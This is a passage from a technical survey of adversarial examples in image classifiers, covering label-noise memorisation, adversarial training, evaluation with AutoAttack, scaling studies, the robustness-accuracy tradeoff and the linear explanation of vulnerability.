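Nakkiran (2019) demonstrated this with "adversarial squares" in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Each picture is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is all black or all white, apart from faint random noise. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, the noise shifts each pixel by at most 0.1. One label in ten is wrong. A simple rule based on average brightness would resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture.

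The effect needs both wrong labels and pixel noise. If all the labels are correct, the network can fit them using brightness alone. Pixel noise makes each square distinguishable; without it, a mislabelled black square would be identical to a correctly labelled one, and the network could not fit both labels. A network that Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the training set was robust, because it had learnt the simple rule but not yet the exceptions. The researchers whose work Nakkiran was criticising accepted that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, but replied that fixing it would not remove those with other causes.

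Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a more general result. Suppose the images fall into k equally common clusters, each containing a single class, and an attacker's budget is large enough to turn any image in a cluster into any other. If a share η of the training labels is wrong, then

m ≥ (k/η) · log(k/δ)

training images are enough to make every image vulnerable with probability at least 1 − δ, for any classifier that fits all the labels.

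With 100 clusters, 1% wrong labels and δ = 0.05, m is about 76,000. Each cluster then has about 760 training images, of which seven or eight on average have the wrong label. The chance that a given cluster has no mislabelled image is about 0.05%, so the chance that at least one of the 100 clusters has none is at most about 5%. Otherwise, an attacker can fool the classifier on any image by moving it onto a mislabelled neighbour. The test error may still be close to zero, because the classifier could be wrong only at those isolated points.

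Sanyal and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments where they trained networks on MNIST after giving some digits random labels. As the share of random labels grew, the error under attack rose sharply, while the test error rose much more slowly. In a simpler task with noisy copies of one 0 and one 1, most of the adversarial examples were close to mislabelled training images in the network's last hidden layer. Adversarial examples were much rarer early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

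Sanyal and colleagues also found wrong labels in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, but said that removing label noise would not be enough to make a network robust. Later work suggests that wrong labels in real datasets reduce robustness much less than random ones. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. The network that fitted these mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The same share of random mistakes reduced robustness more.

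The likely reason is that people mislabel unusual pictures, which have few neighbours. A wrong label on a strange-looking cat gives an attacker a target far from most other cats, while a random labelling mistake is more likely to fall among typical cats.

Paleka and Sanyal also extended the theorem to data that do not form neat clusters, but this version requires an impossibly large training set, which they estimated at more than 10^784 images for MNIST at a budget of 0.2. They proved that no theorem can do much better without further assumptions, because in many dimensions a classifier can confine the effect of each wrong label to a tiny region and remain robust everywhere else. The networks in the experiments evidently did not do this, so how a network classifies the points around a wrong label matters as much as whether it has memorised the label.

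### Recent work on memorisation

*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) studies models that predict a number instead of a class. It proves that any method that fits noisy data too closely is less robust than the best method available, even if its ordinary error is as low as possible. In one experiment, a network predicted the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, the network's ordinary error rose by 14%, while its error under attack more than doubled.

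Their results also contradict the claim that more data should help. In a simulation with one input variable, they increased the training set from 80 points to 300. Error under attack fell from 0.191 to 0.121 for a method that smoothed out the noise, but rose from 1.233 to 2.246 for one that passed through every point. With more points to pass through, the fitted curve has more spikes, so an attacker can reach one with a smaller change to the input.

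This probably does not carry over to images. In Peng and Yang's theory, close fitting becomes seriously harmful once the attacker's changes reach roughly n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d the number of input variables. Ignoring constants, this is 0.06 for 300 cars and two variables. For the 50,000 training images and 3,072 colour values of CIFAR-10, it is 0.996, almost the entire range from black to white, whereas attacks are usually limited to changes of 0.03. The theory assumes that the data spread evenly through the space, which photographs do not, so the figure for images is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a classifier could fit every noisy label in CIFAR-10 without that making it vulnerable.

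Results for linear models are mixed. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that models fitted exactly to noisy data by a standard method are always vulnerable to attack, even when the true rule is robust and the models predict new data well. But Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that a linear classifier trained on attacked examples can memorise noisy data and still be nearly as robust as possible if the attacks are moderate.

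The effect of memorisation on robustness also depends on which examples a model memorises. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that memorising mislabelled images harms robustness, while memorising unusual but correctly labelled ones improves ordinary accuracy and has little effect on robustness. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on attacked images can fit the hardest ones only by memorising their labels, and that leaving those images out of training improves robustness.

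### Whether shared errors could be shared overfitting

Someone who blames overfitting can reply that transfer shows only that networks make the same errors. If many networks fit the same accidental patterns in the same training set, an attack on one should work on the others. This reply is reasonable for Goodfellow's twelve networks, which all learnt from the same digits.

The experiment with two halves of MNIST gives the reply some support. With the larger changes, transfer was 96% to 98% between networks trained on the same half, but only 22% to 50% between networks trained on different halves. Networks A and C, which had the same design but different training digits, shared fewer errors than A and B, which had different designs but the same digits. Part of the weakness therefore seems to come from the particular digits in each half, though the experiment used only three networks. Repeating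 the experiment with larger training sets would help to show how large that part is, because chance patterns weaken as a sample grows and the difference between the two rates should shrink.

Accidents of the sample cannot easily explain the remaining transfer. A chance pattern in one half of MNIST is unlikely to appear in the other, yet perturbations built using networks trained on one half still fooled networks trained on the other. The two groups of networks may have relied on regularities that run through the whole of MNIST, or their similar training may have led them to classify unfamiliar inputs in similar ways. Either could be called "overfitting to the dataset", but the term would then no longer imply that more images of the same kind would help. Fooling images also suggest that more data would not be enough, since a longer search still fooled AlexNet despite its much larger training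 set.

The gap between training and test error therefore cannot explain these errors in general. Memorising label noise does make classifiers vulnerable, but the labelling mistakes people actually make added little vulnerability on CIFAR-10. Poor generalisation in the wide sense fits all of these results, including the linear classifier that was vulnerable despite having no gap. It is also the weakest of the three claims, because it does not explain why such small changes are enough or why different networks fail in the same directions. Some adversarial examples do not transfer, however, as Nakkiran also built perturbations that fooled one network but almost never worked on another.

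## Training against attacks: what more data and larger models achieve

If classifiers fail because they never saw attacked images in training, or saw too few images of any kind, then training them on attacked images or on more images should remove the errors. In more than a decade of work on such training, researchers have raised accuracy under attack from zero to about 75% for CIFAR-10 images and changes of up to 8/255.

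### Minimising the worst case

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked versions of its own training images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with single gradient sign steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

min_θ E_(x, y) [ max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

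The inner part is the attack. With the weights θ fixed, it looks for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss L the most. The outer part is the training, which looks for the weights that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average. In practice, a program repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and shift each one at random within the budget.
2. Run several PGD steps on each image to raise its loss.
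3. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, using the attacked images.
4. Move the weights a small step against those slopes.

Step 3 relies on Danskin's theorem, by which the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the network's weights equals the slope of the loss at the perturbed input that maximizes it. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in training.

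The table compares the effects of one ordinary training step and one adversarial step on the earlier four-pixel classifier, which starts with weights 2, −3, 1 and −2. Both steps use the cat picture and a step size of 1, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.1. A negative score means "dog".

| | Score on the original picture | Score after the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | −0.30 |
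| After one ordinary step | 0.78 | −0.04 |
| After one adversarial step | 0.89 | 0.08 |

After the adversarial step, the weights are about 2.29, −2.83, 1.23 and −1.77, and no change within the budget can produce the label "dog". The attacked picture had a higher loss and therefore steeper slopes, which explains part of the difference.

How well adversarial training works depends on the attack used to generate its training examples. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Training with single gradient sign steps failed when larger perturbations were allowed, because the network learnt to handle only that narrow set of changes and had no resistance to PGD.

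On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary images and 45.8% of images altered by 20 PGD steps with a budget of 8/255. The same design reached 95.2% on ordinary images with ordinary training. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, adversarial training gave an accuracy of 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested.

Adversarial training also makes networks less confident. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that robust networks have a confidence of 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often have a confidence of at least 95%.

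The main drawback is the extra computation, since every PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Defences that only blocked the attack

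Many other defences seemed to work until someone attacked them properly. Often they had made the model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the slope of the rounding step is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But moving a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 still changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. An attacker can therefore ignore the rounding when computing slopes and include it when checking the classifier's answer. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) recounts that researchers defeated a large number of defences by finding ways around such "obfuscated gradients".

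Extreme confidence can have the same effect. If the correct class's score is 1,000 above the others, a computer rounds its probability to exactly 1, and every slope becomes zero.

AutoAttack combines four attacks so that a defence is less likely to pass by blocking one of them:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a different loss, one that stays the same when all the scores grow in proportion.
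- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack changes randomly placed squares and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradients.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that this variety of attacks, and Square Attack in particular, makes it unlikely that obfuscated gradients inflated the results.

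Four defences from 2019 and 2020 on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list have standard accuracies of 89% to 94%, but their robust accuracies under AutoAttack are between 0% and 1.35%.

Because AutoAttack can miss weaknesses, RobustBench also accepts attacks adapted to a particular defence and lists the best known robust accuracy. The method in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal activity. It raised the AutoAttack score of the best CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%, but attacks adapted to work around the added component cut the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's.

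### Overfitting during adversarial training

Adversarial training causes overfitting in the ordinary sense. Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured the error under attack, or robust error, throughout training. Robust error on test images fell to 43.2% soon after the first scheduled cut in the step size, at the 100th pass through the data. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on training images kept falling. In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off.

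The same thing happened on other datasets, here with L-infinity budgets:

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The remedy is to stop training early, based on robust error instead of ordinary error. This matched the gains from several years of new methods. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stability under attack, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, and plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 43.2%. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%, so much of its apparent advantage came from stopping at the right time. Weight decay and altered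 training images did no better than early stopping. Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted.

Robust overfitting explains only part of the problem, however. On CIFAR-10, stopping training at the best point reduced the error on attacked images by 8.2 percentage points, to 43.2%.

### Why robustness may need more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that, under attack, classified nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 47% of test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly, so most of its failure to generalise was a failure of robustness. They suggested that CIFAR-10 might be large enough for ordinary accuracy but too small for robust accuracy.

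Their theory uses a simple model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and d pixels:

x = y · θ* + noise.

The vector θ* is the average image of class +1 and has length √d. The noise is Gaussian and independent for each pixel, and its standard deviation σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

In an example with 10,000 pixels, every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A learner given a single labelled image can use that image, multiplied by its label, as its weights. On a new image, the faint signals in the 10,000 pixels add up to a score of about 10,000 in favour of the correct class. The noise in the two images gives this score a standard deviation of only about 2,600, so the classifier makes fewer than one error in 1,000.

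An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. Most of each weight is noise copied from the one training image, so the weights average about 4.1 in size. The attack therefore lowers the score by about 20,000, and the classifier fails almost every time. If the learner averages ten training images, much of the noise cancels and the weights shrink to an average size of about 1.5. The attack then lowers the score by about 7,500, and the classifier gets roughly 0.5% of attacked images wrong.

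The number of images needed for robustness, ten in this case, grows with the size of the picture. With a million pixels, and noise scaled up in proportion to d^(1/4), the same calculation gives about 100 images for robustness, while one image is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid this. If σ = c₁d^(1/4) and θ* is itself random, any method that sees fewer than about

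ε²√d / log d

images, up to a constant factor, has a robust error close to 50%. In this model, adversarial examples exist even though a robust classifier exists too, simply because the learner lacks the data to find it. The single-image classifier has picked up accidents of its sample, as the overfitting argument says, but its test error is too low to reveal them.

The result depends on the kind of data. In a second data model, every pixel is either −1 or +1. Rounding each pixel to the nearer value erases any small change, so a classifier that rounds first needs no extra data to be robust. MNIST digits are also nearly two-valued, and adding a similar thresholding layer to an MNIST network gave nearly the best robustness known at the time for a perturbation budget of 0.1. Robustness results on MNIST are therefore a poor guide to photographs.

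### Why robustness may need larger models

A robust classifier has to keep its decision boundary outside a box of possible pictures around each image, which can require a more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues found that small MNIST networks that were accurate after ordinary training gave the same answer for every digit when trained against PGD. Larger networks of the same kind could learn to resist the attacks.

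Bubeck and Sellke gave a mathematical reason in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Their measure of fragility is the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of L2 distance. For n training examples with d input values and a model with p parameters, they proved that this constant is at least about

√(nd / p),

leaving out factors that depend on the noise and on how closely the model fits. The proof makes these assumptions:

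- The training labels contain some noise, and the model fits them more closely than the noise would allow any true rule to do.
- The data are spread out so that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of them, a property called isoperimetry.
- The parameters have a limited size, and small changes to them cause only limited changes in the output.

About n parameters can be enough to fit n labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the number of input values per example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so this is roughly 154 million parameters. With a hundredth as many, the theorem's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is ten times higher. Real photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, so the number needed may be much smaller. The theorem also does not apply to a model that does not fit the noise in the labels, and stopping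 training early makes this more likely.

*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) concludes from results of this kind that robust training needs a lot of both data and parameters. Neither is enough without the right training, since large undefended networks still fail under attack almost every time. Zimmerli and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of only 3.2 percentage points in attack success, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a drop of 13.4 points. But they did not test optimised perturbations, and the models with more training data also tended to be larger.

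### How far scaling has gone

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the value of scale directly by adversarially training networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters. Their training sets had 5 million to 100 million CIFAR-like images, which image generators had made at several levels of quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss. With generated images as good as real ones, it is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

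where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink with scale, but E does not. With good data, the formula recommends increasing parameters and images at about the same rate.

A network with 79 million parameters that followed this advice reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%. The previous best standard design had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% with the same training compute. A larger network that followed the advice reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a standard accuracy of 93.68%.

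The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect data. Just matching the study's estimate of human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The study's best network used a little over 10^21 operations, so the forecast extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times more computation. The forecast also depends on the training method and network design staying much the same.

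To find out what might cause such a ceiling, they looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 classified them. The people averaged about 64% correct, some 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. The team judged 727 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like another animal.

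Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match is suggestive, but the estimate relies on three people who knew the project and on attacks aimed at one network. Invalid images account for only 28% of that network's errors. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, so most of the remaining errors are real failures of the classifier.

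Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, went slightly further with a vision transformer. They also varied the share of generated images in its training, using a smaller model and testing it with 40 PGD steps:

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs only | 77.16% | 56.85% |
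| Half generated | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% generated | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| Generated only | 94.41% | 73.56% |

More training images clearly helped, but they did not require new photographs. The generators learnt from the same 50,000 photographs, so RobustBench does not count their images as extra data. CIFAR-10 therefore contained enough information for much better robustness than the 47% of 2018, but earlier training had failed to use it. This weakens the case that the low scores were due to a shortage of data that no method can overcome.

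These are some of the leading results under AutoAttack, next to the 2017 network for comparison:

| Model | Test images and budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 82.45% | 44.07% |
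| Swin-L, a vision transformer | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench, although RobustBench does not rank the model from Wu and colleagues. Scale has helped more on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a robust accuracy of about 71% for a very large vision transformer trained on a collection of around a billion captioned web images. The Swin-L figure, from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, comes from a sample of 1,000 images.

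### The price in ordinary accuracy

Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* compared 184 of them with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models' accuracy was lower by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Only two models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

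Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that such a loss can be unavoidable. In their model, one strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label, say, 95% of the time. There are also many weak features. Suppose there are 10,000, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their average is 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

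An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves that average from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on it is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature resists such a small shift, but relying on it alone limits accuracy to 95%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with a standard error of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most

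δ · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that gets 99% of ordinary cases right can get at most 19% right under attack. More data would not change this limit, because it comes from the features.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real image classes do not overlap in this way. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some colour value, nearly seven times the 0.031 by which an attack may usually change each value. Labelling each picture by its nearest training image would therefore classify every training image correctly under any allowed change. So a classifier can, in principle, be both accurate and robust on these images. Yang and colleagues blamed the conflict between accuracy and robustness on training methods that fail to find such a classifier.

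Their argument shows that such a rule exists for the photographs in the dataset, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new photographs. Nearest-image labelling does badly on new CIFAR-10 pictures. The classes, as people see them, can also be closer together than the photographs are. If a change of 8/255 can make a horse look like another animal, that other class is within the attack's limit even though the dataset has no photograph of it that close to the horse.

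The experiments with generated images support Yang and colleagues, since standard and robust accuracy mostly rose together. The best model from Wu and colleagues has a higher standard accuracy than the undefended network on RobustBench (95.76% against 94.78%), though it has a newer design and was trained for much longer. But some conflict between the two kinds of accuracy remains. When Wu and colleagues increased the weight that TRADES gives to robustness from 2 to 3, robust accuracy rose only from 71.22% to 71.31%, while standard accuracy fell from 95.21% to 94.35%. Raising the weight further lowered both.

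## Small changes that add up: the linear explanation

Adversarial training reduces the damage that small changes do, but it doesn't explain why they do so much. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the effects of many small changes add up. A classifier sums evidence from thousands of pixels, so an attacker who shifts every pixel slightly in the harmful direction can shift the total by a lot.

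### How the shift grows with the number of pixels

Suppose a classifier has two classes and computes a score w · x, the weighted sum of the n pixel values in the image x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score to

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η.

If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving each pixel by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Every pixel then adds ε times the size of its weight, and the total shift is

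ε × n × m,

where m is the mean absolute weight. Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount. For the earlier four-pixel classifier, this gives 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8.

An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker can change each value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the score shifts by about 5.9. A classifier that was 95% confident of the right class, with a score of 3, would end up 95% confident of the wrong one. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by only about 0.015. The attacker's shift is larger than the typical random one by a factor equal to the square root of the number of values, which is 388 here and 28 for an MNIST digit.

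### Why deep networks are nearly linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network behaves much like a weighted sum near any given image, because designers choose units that are easy to train. Backpropagation works out how to adjust the earlier weights by multiplying slopes layer by layer. An S-shaped sigmoid unit has a slope of 0.25 at the middle of its range but only about 0.0025 at an input of 6, where its curve is almost flat. With a few flat units in a row, the product is so close to zero that the earlier weights barely change. Designers therefore keep sigmoid units near the middle, where the curve is almost straight, or use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged.

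A ReLU network's output changes linearly with the image until some unit switches on or off, so the linear formula remains a good approximation if a small change to the image switches few units.

Deep networks are still capable of resisting small changes. With enough hidden units, a network can approximate any continuous function, including one that stays constant around every training image and changes only between them. A single weighted sum cannot do this, because it changes at the same rate everywhere. On this account, the vulnerability comes from ordinary training, which does not require the network to learn such a function and favours designs that respond linearly.

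### Evidence from directions and shared mistakes

If networks are nearly linear, the direction of a perturbation should matter more than the exact point it reaches. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image of a 4 by varying amounts along its gradient sign direction and recorded a maxout network's scores for all ten digits. Plotted against the distance moved, the scores formed straight segments, and the wrong answers filled wide stretches of the line. Szegedy and colleagues had instead compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which lie close to every point but fill no interval. Universal perturbations also fit the linear explanation, since one direction causes errors on many photographs.

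The gradient sign method raised a linear classifier's error on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. It also fools deep networks, even though it treats them as linear, which is further evidence for the linear explanation.

Training on random noise barely helped, which the linear explanation also predicts. Noise adds up to almost nothing in a weighted sum, so training on it should change the network little. A maxout network with ordinary training had an error rate of 89.4% on attacked digits. Training with random changes of the full allowed size left the error at 86.2%, and smaller random changes left it at 90.4%. Training on gradient sign examples reduced it to 17.9%.

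A radial basis function (RBF) network provides a contrast because its units are far from linear. In its simplest form, such a unit computes

exp(−β‖x − μ‖²),

where μ is a stored centre and β sets how quickly the response fades. If the output is 0.6 at some distance from the centre, it is 0.13 at twice that distance. Under the attack with ε = 0.25, an RBF network with no hidden layers misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. The maxout network's average confidence when wrong was 97.6%.

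Goodfellow and colleagues also investigated why different models choose the same wrong class. They suspected that networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, and that this classifier's weights are similar for any large sample of the data. To test this, they compared the RBF network's wrong answers on attacked digits with those of the maxout network and softmax regression.

| Models compared | Same wrong digit, when both were wrong |
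|---|---|
| Maxout network and softmax regression | 84.6% |
| Maxout network and RBF network | 54.3% |
| Softmax regression and RBF network | 53.6% |

The linear model predicted the maxout network's mistakes much better than the RBF network did, as the hypothesis requires. But the RBF network's answers also matched the others' far more often than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that it too behaves partly like a linear model. Very different classifiers could also make the same mistakes because some digits, such as 4 and 9, look alike.

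### Whether more pixels make a classifier easier to fool

Tanay and Griffin objected that the formula leaves out the original score. The attacker's shift grows with n, but so does the original score if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. An attacker can fool a linear classifier when the original score divided by the sum of the absolute weights is smaller than ε. For the four-pixel cat this ratio is 0.5/8, or 0.0625, and adding more pixels with equally strong evidence would not lower it.

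They tested this on 3s and 7s by enlarging the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about 50 times as many pixels. Linear classifiers for the two sizes had the same error rate, 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was 0.16 in the small images and 0.155 in the large ones, so the larger images were not noticeably easier to attack.

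Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues defended a weaker version of the claim in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). A layer with n inputs normally starts training with random weights whose typical size is 1/√n, which keeps its outputs at about the same scale whatever n is. These weights have no relation to the image, so their contributions to the score partly cancel and the score does not grow with n. The attacker's changes all push the score in the same direction, so they add up to about ε × n × 1/√n, or ε√n.

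| Images | Values per image | Shift with weights of 0.01 | Shift with weights of 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 5.9 | 1.5 |

The shifts in the table are for ε = 1/255. With the more realistic weights, going from MNIST to ImageNet multiplies the shift by 14 instead of 192. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the square-root rule holds at the start of training for a wide class of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of architecture.

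To test whether it still holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a convolutional network on each size. Accuracy was the same at every size, but vulnerability grew roughly in proportion to √n. Stronger adversarial training weakened this trend and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

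The two enlargement experiments conflict less than they appear to. Copied or interpolated pixels contain no new information, so a classifier that averages them should be no easier to fool on the enlarged images than on the originals. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, which they had regularised fairly strongly, in effect averaged these pixels, but the convolutional networks did so only when their training penalised sensitivity. Extra pixels can even help if they show real detail. On a 12-class set of ImageNet photographs, adversarially trained networks achieved a better combination of accuracy and robustness at full resolution than on shrunken copies.

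### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples". Tanay and Griffin's pictures, in which one half is noise and the other is black or white, are a counterexample. The classifier is linear and each picture has 10,000 pixels, yet flipping the classification takes a change of 0.5 per pixel, because every pixel in the informative half is strong evidence. Linearity makes a classifier vulnerable only if it relies on many pixels that each provide weak evidence.

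Tanay and Griffin also doubted that the attack on 3s and 7s resembles the attacks on deep networks. The attack on the digits needs a visible change of a quarter of the full brightness range, while the panda that GoogLeNet called a gibbon needed a change of only one brightness step. The linear classifier's weights look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, so the perturbation partly turns one digit into the other, whereas the pattern added to the panda looks like fine noise. The result with enlarged digits shows that image size alone cannot explain this contrast. The linear formula gives the effect of a change once the weights are known, but it does not explain why GoogLeNet's sensitivities look like noise. Tanay and Griffin's own explanation was the tilted decision boundary.

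### Attacks that need more than one step

PGD does more damage to deep networks than a single gradient sign step, which would be impossible if the networks were linear. Mądry and colleagues found that some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, and that perturbations followed that gradient less closely as the budget grew. The networks that learnt to resist single gradient sign steps were still vulnerable to PGD, although they were not nearly linear across the whole budget.

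Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured how much of the damage the linear part explains. For a small L-infinity change, the linear approximation is

increase in loss ≈ ε × (sum of the absolute slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels).

The formula predicts an increase of 0.30 for the four-pixel cat, and the true increase is 0.38. Convolutional networks were trained on CIFAR-10 in several ways, including adversarial training and direct penalties on the slopes. The average size of a network's slopes almost determined how vulnerable it was to an iterated attack, whichever training method was used. Penalising slopes also gave about the same combinations of accuracy and robustness as training on PGD examples.

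Their budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3/255, so the result is mainly evidence about very small changes. At larger budgets the network's nonlinearity matters more, but a single step can still cause much of the loss in accuracy. In the test of ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.1, one step lowered accuracy by 64 percentage points, compared with 79 for ten steps.

### Proofs for networks with random weights

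If near-linearity is the cause, a network should be easy to fool even before training. Several groups have proved this for networks with random weights. An untrained network hasn't learned to classify anything correctly, so an adversarial example here means a nearby input that reverses the sign of the network's output.

The distance in these theorems is usually about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the L2 length of the input and d is the number of values in it. This equals the typical size of a single value. For pictures with a typical pixel value of 0.5, the L2 distance is 0.5 at any resolution, which is also the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10. A change of this size, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, would alter each value by about a third of one brightness step. The theorems leave out constant factors, so these figures only indicate the scale.

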